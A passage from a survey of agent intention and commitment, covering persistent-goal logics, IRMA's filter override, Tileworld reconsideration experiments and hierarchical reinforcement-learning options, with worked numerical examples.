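Levesque and colleagues give a version of the persistent goal that also depends on a background condition $q$, which serves as the agent's reason for having the goal:

$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p, q) \equiv \mathrm{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p) \wedge \mathrm{UNTIL}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(\Box \neg p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(\neg q),\; \mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\big)$$

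For the robot, $p$ is again "the cup is on the desk", and $q$ is "the user wants the cup". If the user says she no longer wants the cup, the robot believes $\neg q$ and may stop. If she changes her mind silently, the robot still believes $q$ and keeps going. If it loses radio contact and becomes unsure what she wants, it believes neither $q$ nor $\neg q$, and the formula still requires it to keep going. A designer who wants the robot to stop as soon as it is no longer sure of $q$ would have to replace $\mathrm{BEL}(\neg q)$ with $\neg\mathrm{BEL}(q)$.

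The formula also guarantees the goal only up to a certain point. When the robot believes the cup can never reach the desk, it has to give up, because its chosen worlds must be ones it believes possible. But if it believes the user has lost interest, it can deliver the cup anyway and still satisfy the definition. A designer who wants the robot to fetch the cup *only* while the user wants the cup therefore has to add a rule that the robot drops the goal once it believes $\neg q$.

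The condition $q$ can itself be a goal of the agent. The robot might have the persistent goal of being in the kitchen, relative to its goal of getting the cup to the desk. If a colleague brings the cup first, the robot no longer has a reason to be in the kitchen and can drop that goal too.

Letting an agent drop a goal can cause trouble when someone else depends on that goal. Levesque and colleagues imagine one driver leading another home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he must give up the goal of leading, and nothing in his own persistent goal stops him from speeding off. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a *joint* persistent goal, under which a partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires the goal of making this known to the other. Bratman's traveller, whose spouse is waiting at the airport, would have to telephone before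 giving up on the flight.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and put persistence into separate rules, so that different agents can follow different ones. In their logic the future branches: *inevitable* means "on every path into the future" and *optional* means "on at least one". Let $I$ stand for $\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)$, the intention that $\varphi$ will come about whichever path the future takes. An expression $A \;\mathrm{U}\; B$ means that $A$ stays true until $B$ becomes true, or for ever if $B$ never does. The three rules are:

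$$\text{Blind:}\quad I \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\,\big(I \;\mathrm{U}\; \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\big)$$

$$\text{Single-minded:}\quad I \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\,\big(I \;\mathrm{U}\; (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

$$\text{Open-minded:}\quad I \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\,\big(I \;\mathrm{U}\; (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

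A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent can also stop when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent can stop when it no longer has the goal.

Suppose a robot is on its way to the kitchen to fetch a cup when the user calls to say that a glass will do. The only cup is in pieces, but the robot doesn't know that yet. If the robot is open-minded and takes its goals from the user, it turns round when the user calls. A single-minded robot carries on to the kitchen because it still believes it can deliver the cup. It gives up when it sees the pieces, whereas a blind robot would keep the goal even then.

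Rao and Georgeff's other axioms allow an agent to intend only what it believes possible, so the blind robot must keep believing that it can deliver the cup, despite the broken pieces. Another axiom rules out keeping an intention for ever. The robot must therefore stop eventually, and it can do so only by coming to believe, falsely, that the cup is on the desk. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blind agent inevitably comes to believe it has succeeded. If all its beliefs are also true, it does succeed, so no blind robot with only true beliefs could exist in a house where the only cup is broken.

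Cohen and Levesque's theory has a similar theorem. Creel reports that the computer scientist Munindar Singh illustrated the problem with the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, stand on top of Mount Everest. Suppose someone has this persistent goal, never comes to believe it impossible, and has only true beliefs about it. By assumption, nobody keeps such a goal forever, and this person can drop it only on believing that Kohl has reached the top. So Kohl gets there, although neither of them has tried. The conclusion follows from the assumption that the goal must end and does not depend on anything the agent does. Rao and Georgeff concede that their theorem also holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

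Their rules improve on Cohen and Levesque's in one respect. The persistent-goal formula covers only what actually happens. On a windless day, the maximiser on the line wants to reach +10, believes it isn't there, and keeps wanting this until it arrives, so it has a persistent goal even though it chooses afresh at every step. By contrast, "inevitable" covers every path the future might take, including one on which a gust blows the agent back to −2. There the maximiser would turn round while +10 was still within reach, so it is not single-minded. It is open-minded, because its intention lasts as long as its goal. Open-minded commitment therefore prevents an agent from dropping an intention while it keeps the goal, but doesn't prevent it from dropping the goal.

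### Too fanatical or empty

Singh (1991) argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that persistent goals are too hard to give up. In one example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He has neither reached Mars nor come to believe that he can't, so he has to keep the goal. Adding a background condition doesn't help if his reason was to get into the history books, since he may still want that.

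A defender could choose a different $q$ for Joe, such as "going to Mars is still worth the trouble". Singh thinks this makes the idea of commitment empty. A rational agent should keep an intention only while doing so is beneficial, but an agent that has to check this at every moment gains nothing from having the intention. Likewise, on the line, if $q$ is "+10 is the nearer goal" and the agent drops +10 whenever it believes $q$ is false, it turns round at −2 just as the maximiser would.

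But $q$ doesn't have to be so demanding. If it is "+10 is at most fifteen steps away", the agent carries on from −2, where it has twelve steps to go, and gives up at −9, where it has nineteen. It keeps a goal it wouldn't now choose, but only within that distance, and it never has to compare the two goals. Singh's argument holds when $q$ amounts to "this is still best", but with a cruder condition, commitment can still affect what the agent does.

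Singh's own proposal gives each intention a number for the effort or risk the agent will accept, ideally equal to the benefit it expects. The agent reconsiders only after going well beyond that amount, or after running out of methods with acceptably low effort and risk. In a simplified version, the agent on the line allows itself twelve steps to reach +10 and reconsiders when it has used them. It takes three steps, is blown from +3 back to −2, and takes the remaining nine to reach +7. When it reconsiders, +10 is three steps away, so it carries on. With an allowance of four steps, it would have reconsidered at −1 and turned round. The number is based on the goal's worth when the agent chose it, so it gives no protection against a much better goal appearing on the second step.

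On Singh's definition, a rational agent shouldn't be more committed to its means than to its ends. But Rao and Georgeff consider an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means "particularly interesting". A robot like this could drop the goal of delivering the cup at 10:05 and still walk to the kitchen. Refusing to rethink means may save effort while the agent still has the end, but the robot's empty-handed walk supports Singh's definition because it no longer serves the goal.

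Other difficulties come from the details of Cohen and Levesque's formula. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false, so a farmer who has just planted alfalfa can't intend to plant it again next, because "I have just planted alfalfa" is already true. Creel repairs this by letting the farmer intend a result, such as next season's yield. Singh also showed that an agent in the original theory can't hold several intentions at once when it doesn't know which it will complete first, as is the case for most people with a list of errands.

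### Ranking goals

None of these rules specifies what an agent should do when its goals conflict. Rao and Georgeff say they cover only how agents maintain intentions, not how they form or reconsider them. Levesque and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a changing set of priorities would work better than a fixed condition $q$. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) develops a theory with such priorities.

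Their agent ranks its goals. At every step it starts with all the futures it considers possible and keeps those that satisfy its highest-ranked goal. From these it keeps the ones that also satisfy the next goal, and so on down the list, skipping any goal that would leave no futures. The goals it doesn't skip are its *chosen* goals, and the skipped ones stay on the list as *inactive* goals.

In the paper's example, an agent has three goals, in order of priority: to be rich, to get a PhD, and to be happy. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with both being rich and being happy, so it pursues wealth and happiness, and the PhD is inactive. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. The PhD is now the highest-priority goal it can achieve, so it pursues the PhD, and happiness becomes inactive. The agent has stopped pursuing happiness without achieving it, finding it impossible, or deciding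 to remove it from its list.

Such an agent is a maximiser with a longer list of goals. Khan and Lespérance admit that its chosen goals persist less than Bratman's intentions and that recomputing them at every step may waste resources. Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, calls such agents "optimizing" and contrasts them with "committed" agents, which keep their current intentions even when an incompatible goal of higher priority becomes available. A committed agent that was pursuing happiness at the time of the bankruptcy would continue to pursue it rather than take up the PhD. Khan based his agent programming language on the committed version.

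### Committing to a time

A persistent goal requires only that the agent want something to happen *eventually*, so a robot that plans to bring the cup next year still has one. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a household robot named Bobby. The first version abandons each task as soon as somebody gives it another. An updated version keeps its tasks but puts them all off until just before the deadline, and an open bridge delays it until the grocery shop has closed. The next version has a timetable but can't rearrange it, so it can't shop at two because it is cleaning from noon to three, and there is no dinner.

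The paper defines an intention as a pair $(a, t)$, an action and the time at which the agent will do it. Bobby is committed to its intentions as long as they are *coherent* with its beliefs, meaning that its beliefs don't rule out carrying them all out together. If Bobby has enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both, it may believe each purchase is possible, but it can't coherently intend to make both. Bobby doesn't have to be sure that an intended action will be possible, as long as it doesn't believe the action will be impossible. It can plan tonight's dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming, but must drop the plan if it learns that they aren't.

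Coherence is a weak test. If Bobby plans to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, the plan may still be coherent because Bobby could rob a bank at time 1. If robbery is the only way to afford both, Bobby's intentions may even commit it to the robbery, however much it wants to avoid one. The theory also treats every new intention as already decided and works out which older ones must be dropped, so it doesn't determine whether Bobby should accept the cleaning job.

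### Measuring intention from outside

All these definitions need access to what the agent believes and wants. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, instead analyses an agent's behaviour after the event, to help settle who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. The agent acts in a model where each action has known probabilities of leading to different states. Its *agency* with respect to an outcome is the difference between the highest and the lowest probability of that outcome that it could have brought about. The *intention quotient* gives the position of its actual policy within that range:

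$$\frac{P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

If a car's driving could have made the chance of hitting a pedestrian anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and actually made it 0.7, then the car's agency was 0.8 and its intention quotient was 0.75. A high quotient is evidence that the car was aiming at the collision, but it doesn't show that the car had settled on anything. For example, on a windless line, the maximiser and the committed agent at +1 are both certain to reach +10, so both have a quotient of 1.

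### Dropping conditions and Bratman's theory

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, claim to account for the roles Bratman gives to intentions, and they do account for some. If the robot drops the cup on the way and the cup survives, the robot still believes the cup isn't on the desk, so it must keep the goal. It also can't have two goals that it believes are incompatible, a constraint Bratman used to separate intentions from desires.

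The definitions capture planning less well. Bratman's traveller has to find a way to the airport, but the person who wants Kohl on Everest has a persistent goal without taking any step towards it. Van Zee and colleagues point out that even their coherence requirement is weaker than Bratman's demand for means-end coherence, since Bobby may assume that the conditions for an action will somehow be met and not plan to meet them.

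A larger omission is the reason for keeping a goal. Bratman argues for stability partly because thinking takes time and effort, which neither Cohen and Levesque's definition nor Rao and Georgeff's rules take into account. A robot that reconsiders its goal every second and always decides to keep it satisfies the same formula as one that never reconsiders. The formula also treats +10 the same from −2 as from −9, whereas Bratman requires people to reconsider when a change is obviously worth the trouble. A suitable $q$ can allow the agent to give up at −9, but only if the agent notices that $q$ is false.

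Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designing agents, not as a logic for the agents to reason with. For that purpose the omission matters less, because a designer can use the formula to test whether a robot gave up too early. The designer still needs a separate rule for how often the robot should stop to check whether the user wants the cup.

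## Rules for when to reconsider a goal

A robot that checks its goal at every step gets little done, but one that never checks may keep pursuing a goal that no longer matters, such as fetching a cup nobody wants. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed that the robot run a quick test on whatever comes up and reconsider its goal only when the test gives it a reason to. Their design later became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. They didn't specify what the test should check, and much of the later work addresses that question.

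### The filter and the override

An IRMA agent works in a loop. Suppose it plans to buy a certain book today and attend a meeting at one. One part of the agent looks for ways to fill in these plans, such as walking to the bookshop or taking the bus. Another part proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, which might be an opportunity or a threat.

A *compatibility filter* compares each option with the agent's existing plans. If the option fits, the agent weighs it against any alternatives and adds the best one to its plans. If the option clashes, as a long lunch at one o'clock would, the agent normally ignores it. But a second test, the *filter override*, runs alongside the filter and picks out clashing options that may be important enough to consider anyway. A burst pipe at home would probably trigger it. The agent would then weigh going home against going to the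 meeting, and might still choose the meeting.

The filter can be crude. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could compare only times and places, which a computer can do quickly. They accept that some filters will be "leaky" and let through options that clash with existing plans, while others will be "clogged" and block options that would have fitted.

The override must also be quick, because if it took as much work as deliberation, the agent could skip it and deliberate about everything. Cariani points out that a quick override must be fallible if the agent needs to deliberate at all. If it let through exactly the options the agent would go on to choose, the agent could adopt them without deliberating.

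Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that has come to repair a faulty computer display. Rosie plans to replace the picture tube and has brought a new one.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Thinks again and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Thinks again and repairs it | No, the repair is only slightly better and the thinking took too long |
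| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Thinks again and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the new one | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would crowd out other work | Carries on | Yes |

Rosie is *cautious* in the first three cases and *bold* in the others. In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube. Bratman and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because comparing the tubes and then switching would have been worse overall.

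Every setting of the override handles some cases badly. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever an alternative to replacing one appears, even though this wastes time on tubes that are about to fail. Making the override less sensitive would save that time, at the risk of not noticing that a display only needed its contrast turned up.

In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust the override itself, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment is harder because Rosie can count the times that thinking again changed nothing, but can't tell whether the spare tube it ignored was better. To find out, Rosie would occasionally have to compare tubes that the override would normally keep out of deliberation.

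A goal can also become outdated because the facts that led to it have changed, even if no new option has appeared. Bratman and colleagues left open how an agent should watch for this. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes agents that keep a list of the facts that led them to start each subtask. When one of those facts stops being true, the agent drops the subtask without deliberating.

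The method can fail when the agent relies on conclusions stored in memory. In one of Wray and Laird's examples, a simulated fighter pilot counts more enemy planes than friendly ones and chooses a defensive attack. Then an enemy plane flees, leaving the sides equal. Under the pilot's own rules, it should now switch to an offensive attack, but the old count is still in memory, so it keeps defending. Wray and Laird want the architecture to catch such cases so that programmers don't have to foresee every fact that each stored conclusion might depend on.

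### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing rules about when to reconsider a goal. The agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, and holes appear and disappear while the agent works. The set-up is an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

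As Cariani recounts, the agent can deliberate by simply picking the hole with the most points, or it can compare holes by their *likely value*. For a hole $h$ that needs $n$ tiles, with the agent at $a$ and the tiles at $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

This is roughly points per step of work. The 2 is there presumably because the agent has to go out to each tile and come back with it. The override uses only the points, and reopens deliberation when

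$$\text{points of new hole} - \text{points of current hole} > v$$

where the designer chooses the margin $v$. A large $v$ makes the agent bold, and a $v$ of minus infinity makes it deliberate about every hole that appears.

Suppose the agent is heading for hole A when holes B and C appear. Each hole needs one tile.

| Hole | Points | Steps from agent | Steps from hole to nearest tile | Likely value |
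|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 5 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

If $v$ is 2, both new holes trigger the override, because B is worth 4 points more than A and C is worth 3 more. The agent deliberates and goes to C, which has more than twice A's likely value. If $v$ is 5, neither hole triggers the override, so the agent continues to A and misses C.

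The smaller margin does better here, though the agent also spends time considering B, which is worse than what it already had. Setting $v$ to 3 would be worse still, because the agent would consider B but not C. B has more points than C and the override compares only points, so no margin can admit C and exclude B.

An agent could also work out all three likely values almost instantly and do without the override. Pollack and Ringuette conceded that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is this simple. An experiment can show that filtering helps only if deliberation takes long enough to be worth avoiding.

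### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran a simpler Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scores by walking to a hole. They replaced the override with a rule that set how often the agent reconsidered its goal. Their cautious agent did so at every step, their bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and an intermediate agent after a fixed number of steps. (Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", since changing plans can be bold too.) According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones did best when it changed very fast.

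The longer planning takes, the more time an agent loses by reconsidering. If planning takes four steps and moving one square takes one, a cautious agent, which replans after every square, needs 50 steps to reach a hole ten squares away. An agent that replans after every five squares needs 18, and a bold agent, which plans only once, needs 14. The cautious agent's replanning is worthwhile only if a much better hole is likely to appear on the way.

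Schut and Wooldridge ran similar experiments in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score as a share of the maximum possible score. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 world steps per agent step. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 world steps. At a rate of 28, an average hole was open for about 21 agent steps, long enough for the agent to cross the grid. At a rate of 80, it was open for seven or eight.

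When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is surprising, because checking seems to have no downside when planning is instant. The agents always chose the nearest hole, which isn't always the best one, so the cautious agent may have done worse because it kept turning aside for nearer holes while older ones closed. The cautious agent's effectiveness fell most as planning time increased.

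Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* returns to the filter and override, using a more complicated Tileworld because the original gave agents very little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent burns fuel and has to refill at a filling station. It can carry several tiles at once, though this burns fuel faster. It can also stockpile tiles, and it earns extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, one tick being the time the agent takes to move one square.

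More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent did at least as well as the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not enormous. The evidence for a difference was strongest at middle rates of change. The $t$ statistic, which measures a difference against the random variation between runs, was 1.1 in the slowest-changing world, rose to 7.0 at a rate of 20 and fell to 0.7 in the fastest-changing world, so the difference wasn't statistically significant at either extreme.

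Pollack explains that a slow world presents few new options and usually leaves time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options and less time to consider them. But missing a good option also does more harm, because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks and each success counts for more. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly.

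Unlike Schut and Wooldridge, Pollack found no rate of change at which caution was better. The two results are probably compatible. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent overtook the bold one when thinking took no time, while Pollack designed the extended Tileworld to give agents more to think about. Pollack's most committed agent could also occasionally override its commitment and change course mid-plan, which a bold agent in the simpler experiments never did. Pollack's results therefore support commitment with an override, not the stronger claim that agents should never reconsider before finishing a plan.

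### Treating deliberation as an action

A designer who builds in a fixed level of boldness has to know in advance how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to work this out while running. They used a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in which thinking is one more action the agent can take, with a value of its own:

$$\text{value of deliberating} = \text{expected improvement in the next action} - \text{cost of the time taken}$$

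The agent deliberates if this is positive, and otherwise takes the next step of its plan. Deciding whether to deliberate is an example of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning.

The agent can't calculate the improvement exactly without deliberating, so it has to estimate it. For Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge compared two quantities. One is the distance $D$ to the hole the agent is heading for. The other is $\bar{D}/N$, where $\bar{D}$ is the average distance from the agent to all the squares of the grid and $N$ is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent keeps walking if

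$$D < \frac{\bar{D}}{N}$$

and deliberates otherwise. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole is, since the more holes have opened, the nearer the closest is likely to be. The agent doesn't look for new holes at this stage. It gets $N$ from the rate at which holes usually appear.

Suppose the agent sets off for a hole ten steps away, the average distance stays at 12, and a new hole opens every four steps. After five steps the agent has five to go, which is less than $\bar{D}/N$ at 12/1.25, or 9.6, so it keeps walking. It reaches the hole without reconsidering. If a new hole opens every two steps, then after four steps the agent has six to go and $\bar{D}/N$ is also 6, so it stops to deliberate. If one opens at every step, it stops after two steps. The formula thus moves the agent from bold to cautious as new holes open faster.

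When planning took no time, this *adaptive* agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent almost disappeared. Schut and Wooldridge argue that it was still better because it moved much less. But an agent that spends more of its time planning will move less, so moving less doesn't by itself show that it was more efficient.

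Schut and Wooldridge also found that the adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer. Bratman would expect the opposite, since he defends stable plans partly because thinking takes time and effort. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it has reason to plan again sooner. But the result may also come from the formula they used. The Tileworld formula leaves out the general theory's penalty for thinking, so slower planning affects it only by giving new holes more time to appear, which raises $N$ and makes the agent reconsider earlier.

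All these experiments compare one rule of thumb with another. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, by Simari and Parsons, compares agents that use such rules with one that has worked out the best action for every possible situation in advance. That agent, like the maximiser on the line, has no use for a stored goal. The difficulty is the number of situations. On a grid of $n$ by $n$ squares, the agent can be on any of $n^2$ squares and each square may or may not contain a hole, which gives $n^2 2^{n^2}$ situations. That is about a million for a 4-by-4 grid and roughly $10^{16}$ for a 7-by-7 one.

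Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as an agent that considers only the three nearest holes. On the 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation beat Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent even when planning took that agent no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the adaptive agent did much better in slowly changing worlds and never did worse. Part of its advantage may come from better information, because it could see every hole and the approximations couldn't. With that reservation, the results fit Bratman's view that stored goals are useful to agents that can't work everything out.

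### Cariani's proposal

Cariani objects to all of these rules. Comparing points works only when points are what matters. For example, a Tileworld agent might want to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 95 and is heading for a 10-point hole ten steps away when a 5-point hole opens two steps away. The nearer hole would get it to 100 sooner, but a positive margin $v$ would rule that hole out because it is worth fewer points. A timetable also seems wrong, because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, and the passing of time is a poor guide to that.

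Designers could replace points with the overall desirability of each option. This override would cover every case, but it would no longer take less computation than deliberation, because deliberation consists of working out that desirability.

Cariani also doubts that Schut and Wooldridge's two distances are good estimates of value. Their formula leaves out how many points each hole is worth and where the new holes are. It also makes an agent near the edge of the grid more likely to keep its goal, merely because the average square is further away. Cariani thinks calling this simple test of the surroundings "metareasoning" explains very little. Cariani seems right about the formula, but the theory behind it is still useful because it specifies what a quick test should predict.

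Cariani's own proposal starts from the various factors that make an option desirable, which he calls its *determinants*. In Tileworld they include points and distances. Some determinants are expensive to find out, and the override should ignore those. It should use only the ones the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. Write $d_i$ for how good an option is on one of these. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one $i$,

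$$d_i(\text{new option}) - d_i(\text{current goal}) > \tau_i$$

where each determinant has its own threshold $\tau_i$. The comparison applies only to options that answer the same question, such as "which hole should I fill next?" Pollack and Ringuette's override is the special case with points as the only determinant.

A second rule solves the earlier problem with holes B and C. The agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth over 5 points more than its current one or is more than one step nearer. C is two steps nearer than A, so the agent reconsiders. B is further away and worth only 4 points more, so the agent ignores it. On the line from the opening example, an agent that reconsiders when the other goal is more than five steps nearer would keep going at −2, where the other goal is four steps nearer, and reconsider at −9, where it is eighteen steps nearer.

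But signals that are quick to compute can mislead. In another case, the agent is again heading for A when hole D opens three steps away, worth 14 points. The nearest tile is eight steps from D, so D's likely value is 14/19, or 0.74, compared with 1.00 for A. Because D is worth 8 points more than A, the agent stops to deliberate, then carries on to A. D's distance from any tile doesn't count against it at the override stage, even if the agent knows about it, because the rule requires only one big enough improvement.

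After a single false alarm, the agent still has the right goal and loses only the time it spent thinking. Repeated false alarms are more serious. If thinking takes three ticks and a hole like D opens every four, the agent can move in only one tick out of four. A four-step walk then takes sixteen ticks, and hole A may have closed by the time the agent arrives.

The agent can also miss a good option because no single improvement is big enough. Hole E is worth 10 points, three steps away and one step from a tile. It beats A by 4 points and one step, but neither difference passes its threshold, even though E's likely value is 10/5, or 2.00, twice A's. Lowering the thresholds would let the agent notice E but would also cause more false alarms.

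Adding more determinants also makes false alarms more likely. Almost any job is better than one's present job in some way, such as the pay or the commute, so a person who checked enough of these would be reconsidering all the time. Thresholds probably have to rise as the list gets longer, and the agent will then miss more options like E. A designer could have the override compare options by the sum of several known determinants, which would catch E and reject D, but each determinant added to the sum brings the override closer to full deliberation.

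Cariani calls for simulations to compare the proposal with its rivals, but doesn't specify how to set the thresholds. A designer could choose them by hand, as Pollack and Ringuette did with $v$, or have the agent learn them from experience, as some reinforcement-learning agents learn a penalty for switching.

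## How hierarchical controllers hold a goal across steps

A rule for reconsidering a goal matters only if the agent would otherwise keep the goal, so the agent needs a way to carry the goal from one step to the next. Most hierarchical controllers store it in a variable. The upper level sets the variable, and the lower level reads it at every step until something resets it.

### Options

In reinforcement learning, the stored variable is often an *option*, a behaviour that lasts several steps. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, give the standard definition, in which an option $o$ has three parts:

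- the *start set*, which contains the states where the agent may begin the option
- the *inner policy* $\pi(a \mid s, o)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$ while the option is running
- the *termination function* $\beta(s, o)$, which gives the probability that the option stops when the agent enters state $s$

On the line from the opening example, the option "go to +10" could start anywhere. Its inner policy always moves right, and its termination function is 1 at +10 and 0 everywhere else.

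In *call-and-return* execution, an upper-level policy $\mu(o \mid s)$ picks an option, the agent follows that option's inner policy until the option ends, and then the upper level picks again. For the upper level, the walk from 0 to +10 is a single decision that takes ten steps and is worth 0.904. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), points out that hundreds of steps can shrink to a handful of such decisions, which makes learning and planning much easier.

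An option doesn't need a goal; it could be "make ten moves to the right". If an agent starts at 0 with this option and a gust blows it from +3 back to −2, it makes its seven remaining moves and stops at +5. With the option "go to +10", it would make twelve more moves and reach +10. Klissarov and colleagues reserve the name *subgoal options* for options that have an objective, and only these hold a goal.

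### The current option as part of the state

Suppose two agents are at −2. One was walking left, and the other was walking right when a gust blew it there. Every option has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and the upper level always picks the nearer goal, which from −2 is −10. The agent that was walking left will keep walking left whether or not its option stops. The other will keep walking right with probability 0.9 and turn round with probability 0.1. The agents have the same position and rules, so predicting what each will do also requires knowing which option it is following.

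Harb and colleagues therefore treat the state and the option together as one larger state. If the agent is in state $s$ with option $o$ and takes action $a$, the probability that it ends up in state $s'$ with option $o'$ is

$$\tilde{P}(s', o' \mid s, o, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,\Big[\big(1 - \beta(s', o)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[o' = o] + \beta(s', o)\,\mu(o' \mid s')\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[o' = o]$ is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 if it changes. The factor outside the bracket describes how the world responds to the action. Inside the bracket, the old option either continues, with probability $1 - \beta$, or stops, in which case the upper level picks again and may pick the same one. For the agent that the wind blew to −2, the probability of still having "right" is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

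If $\beta$ is 1 everywhere, the old option $o$ drops out of the bracket, and the agent chooses afresh at every step. With any lower value, the agent's past choice affects what it does now, so the agent is partly committed to that choice.

How long the commitment lasts depends on $\beta$. If an option has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, it runs for ten steps without stopping with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. It can stay in force longer because the upper level may pick it again after it stops. If the upper level picks between two options with equal probability after each stop, the option changes with probability 0.05 per step, and the same one stays in force for all ten steps with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If the upper level made that choice at every step, the probability would be $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001.

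Even a loose commitment saves a lot of walking. Let $p$ be the chance that the option changes at each step. The same kind of equation that gave the reselector's 100 steps shows that an agent starting at 0 takes on average

$$1 + \frac{81p + 9}{1 - p}$$

steps to reach either goal. At $p = 0.5$ this agent is the reselector and needs 100 steps. At $p = 0.05$ it needs about 14.7, even though its upper level still chooses by tossing a coin, and at $p = 0$ it needs ten.

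Designers often end an option with a clock rather than a chance of stopping at each step. An option with a ten-step clock always lasts ten steps, whereas one with a 10% chance of stopping at each step averages ten steps but ends after the first one time in ten. Klissarov and colleagues note that the clock has a drawback, since the state and the option are no longer enough to predict what happens next. The agent also has to store how long the option has been running.

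### Subgoals held for a fixed interval

Dayan and Hinton's *feudal* reinforcement learning (1993) uses assigned subgoals instead of a set of options. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, a "manager" at each level sets subgoals for the "workers" below and rewards them for achieving those subgoals. The manager's picture of the world leaves out details that the workers deal with. This probably helps keep the subgoals steady. For example, if the manager tracks only which room a worker is in, the worker's movements within that room give it no reason to change the subgoal.

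*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this arrangement to a simulated four-legged robot that has to get through mazes and push blocks aside. In the paper's method, HIRO, the upper level sets a new subgoal every $c$ steps, which is a desired *change* in the position of the robot and its limbs, such as "five units to the right". The lower level's reward is minus the robot's distance from the target, whether or not reaching that target helps with the maze.

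A relative subgoal can't simply stay the same from step to step, because its target would move along with the robot. HIRO therefore recalculates it after every step. If the robot was in state $s_t$ with subgoal $g_t$ and is now in state $s_{t+1}$, the new subgoal is

$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

Suppose the robot is at position 2 on a line when the upper level tells it to move five units right. It walks to 3, then to 5, and then slips back to 4.

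| Position | Subgoal under HIRO's rule | Target | Subgoal copied unchanged | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +5 | 7 | +5 | 7 |
| 3 | +4 | 7 | +5 | 8 |
| 5 | +2 | 7 | +5 | 10 |
| 4 | +3 | 7 | +5 | 9 |

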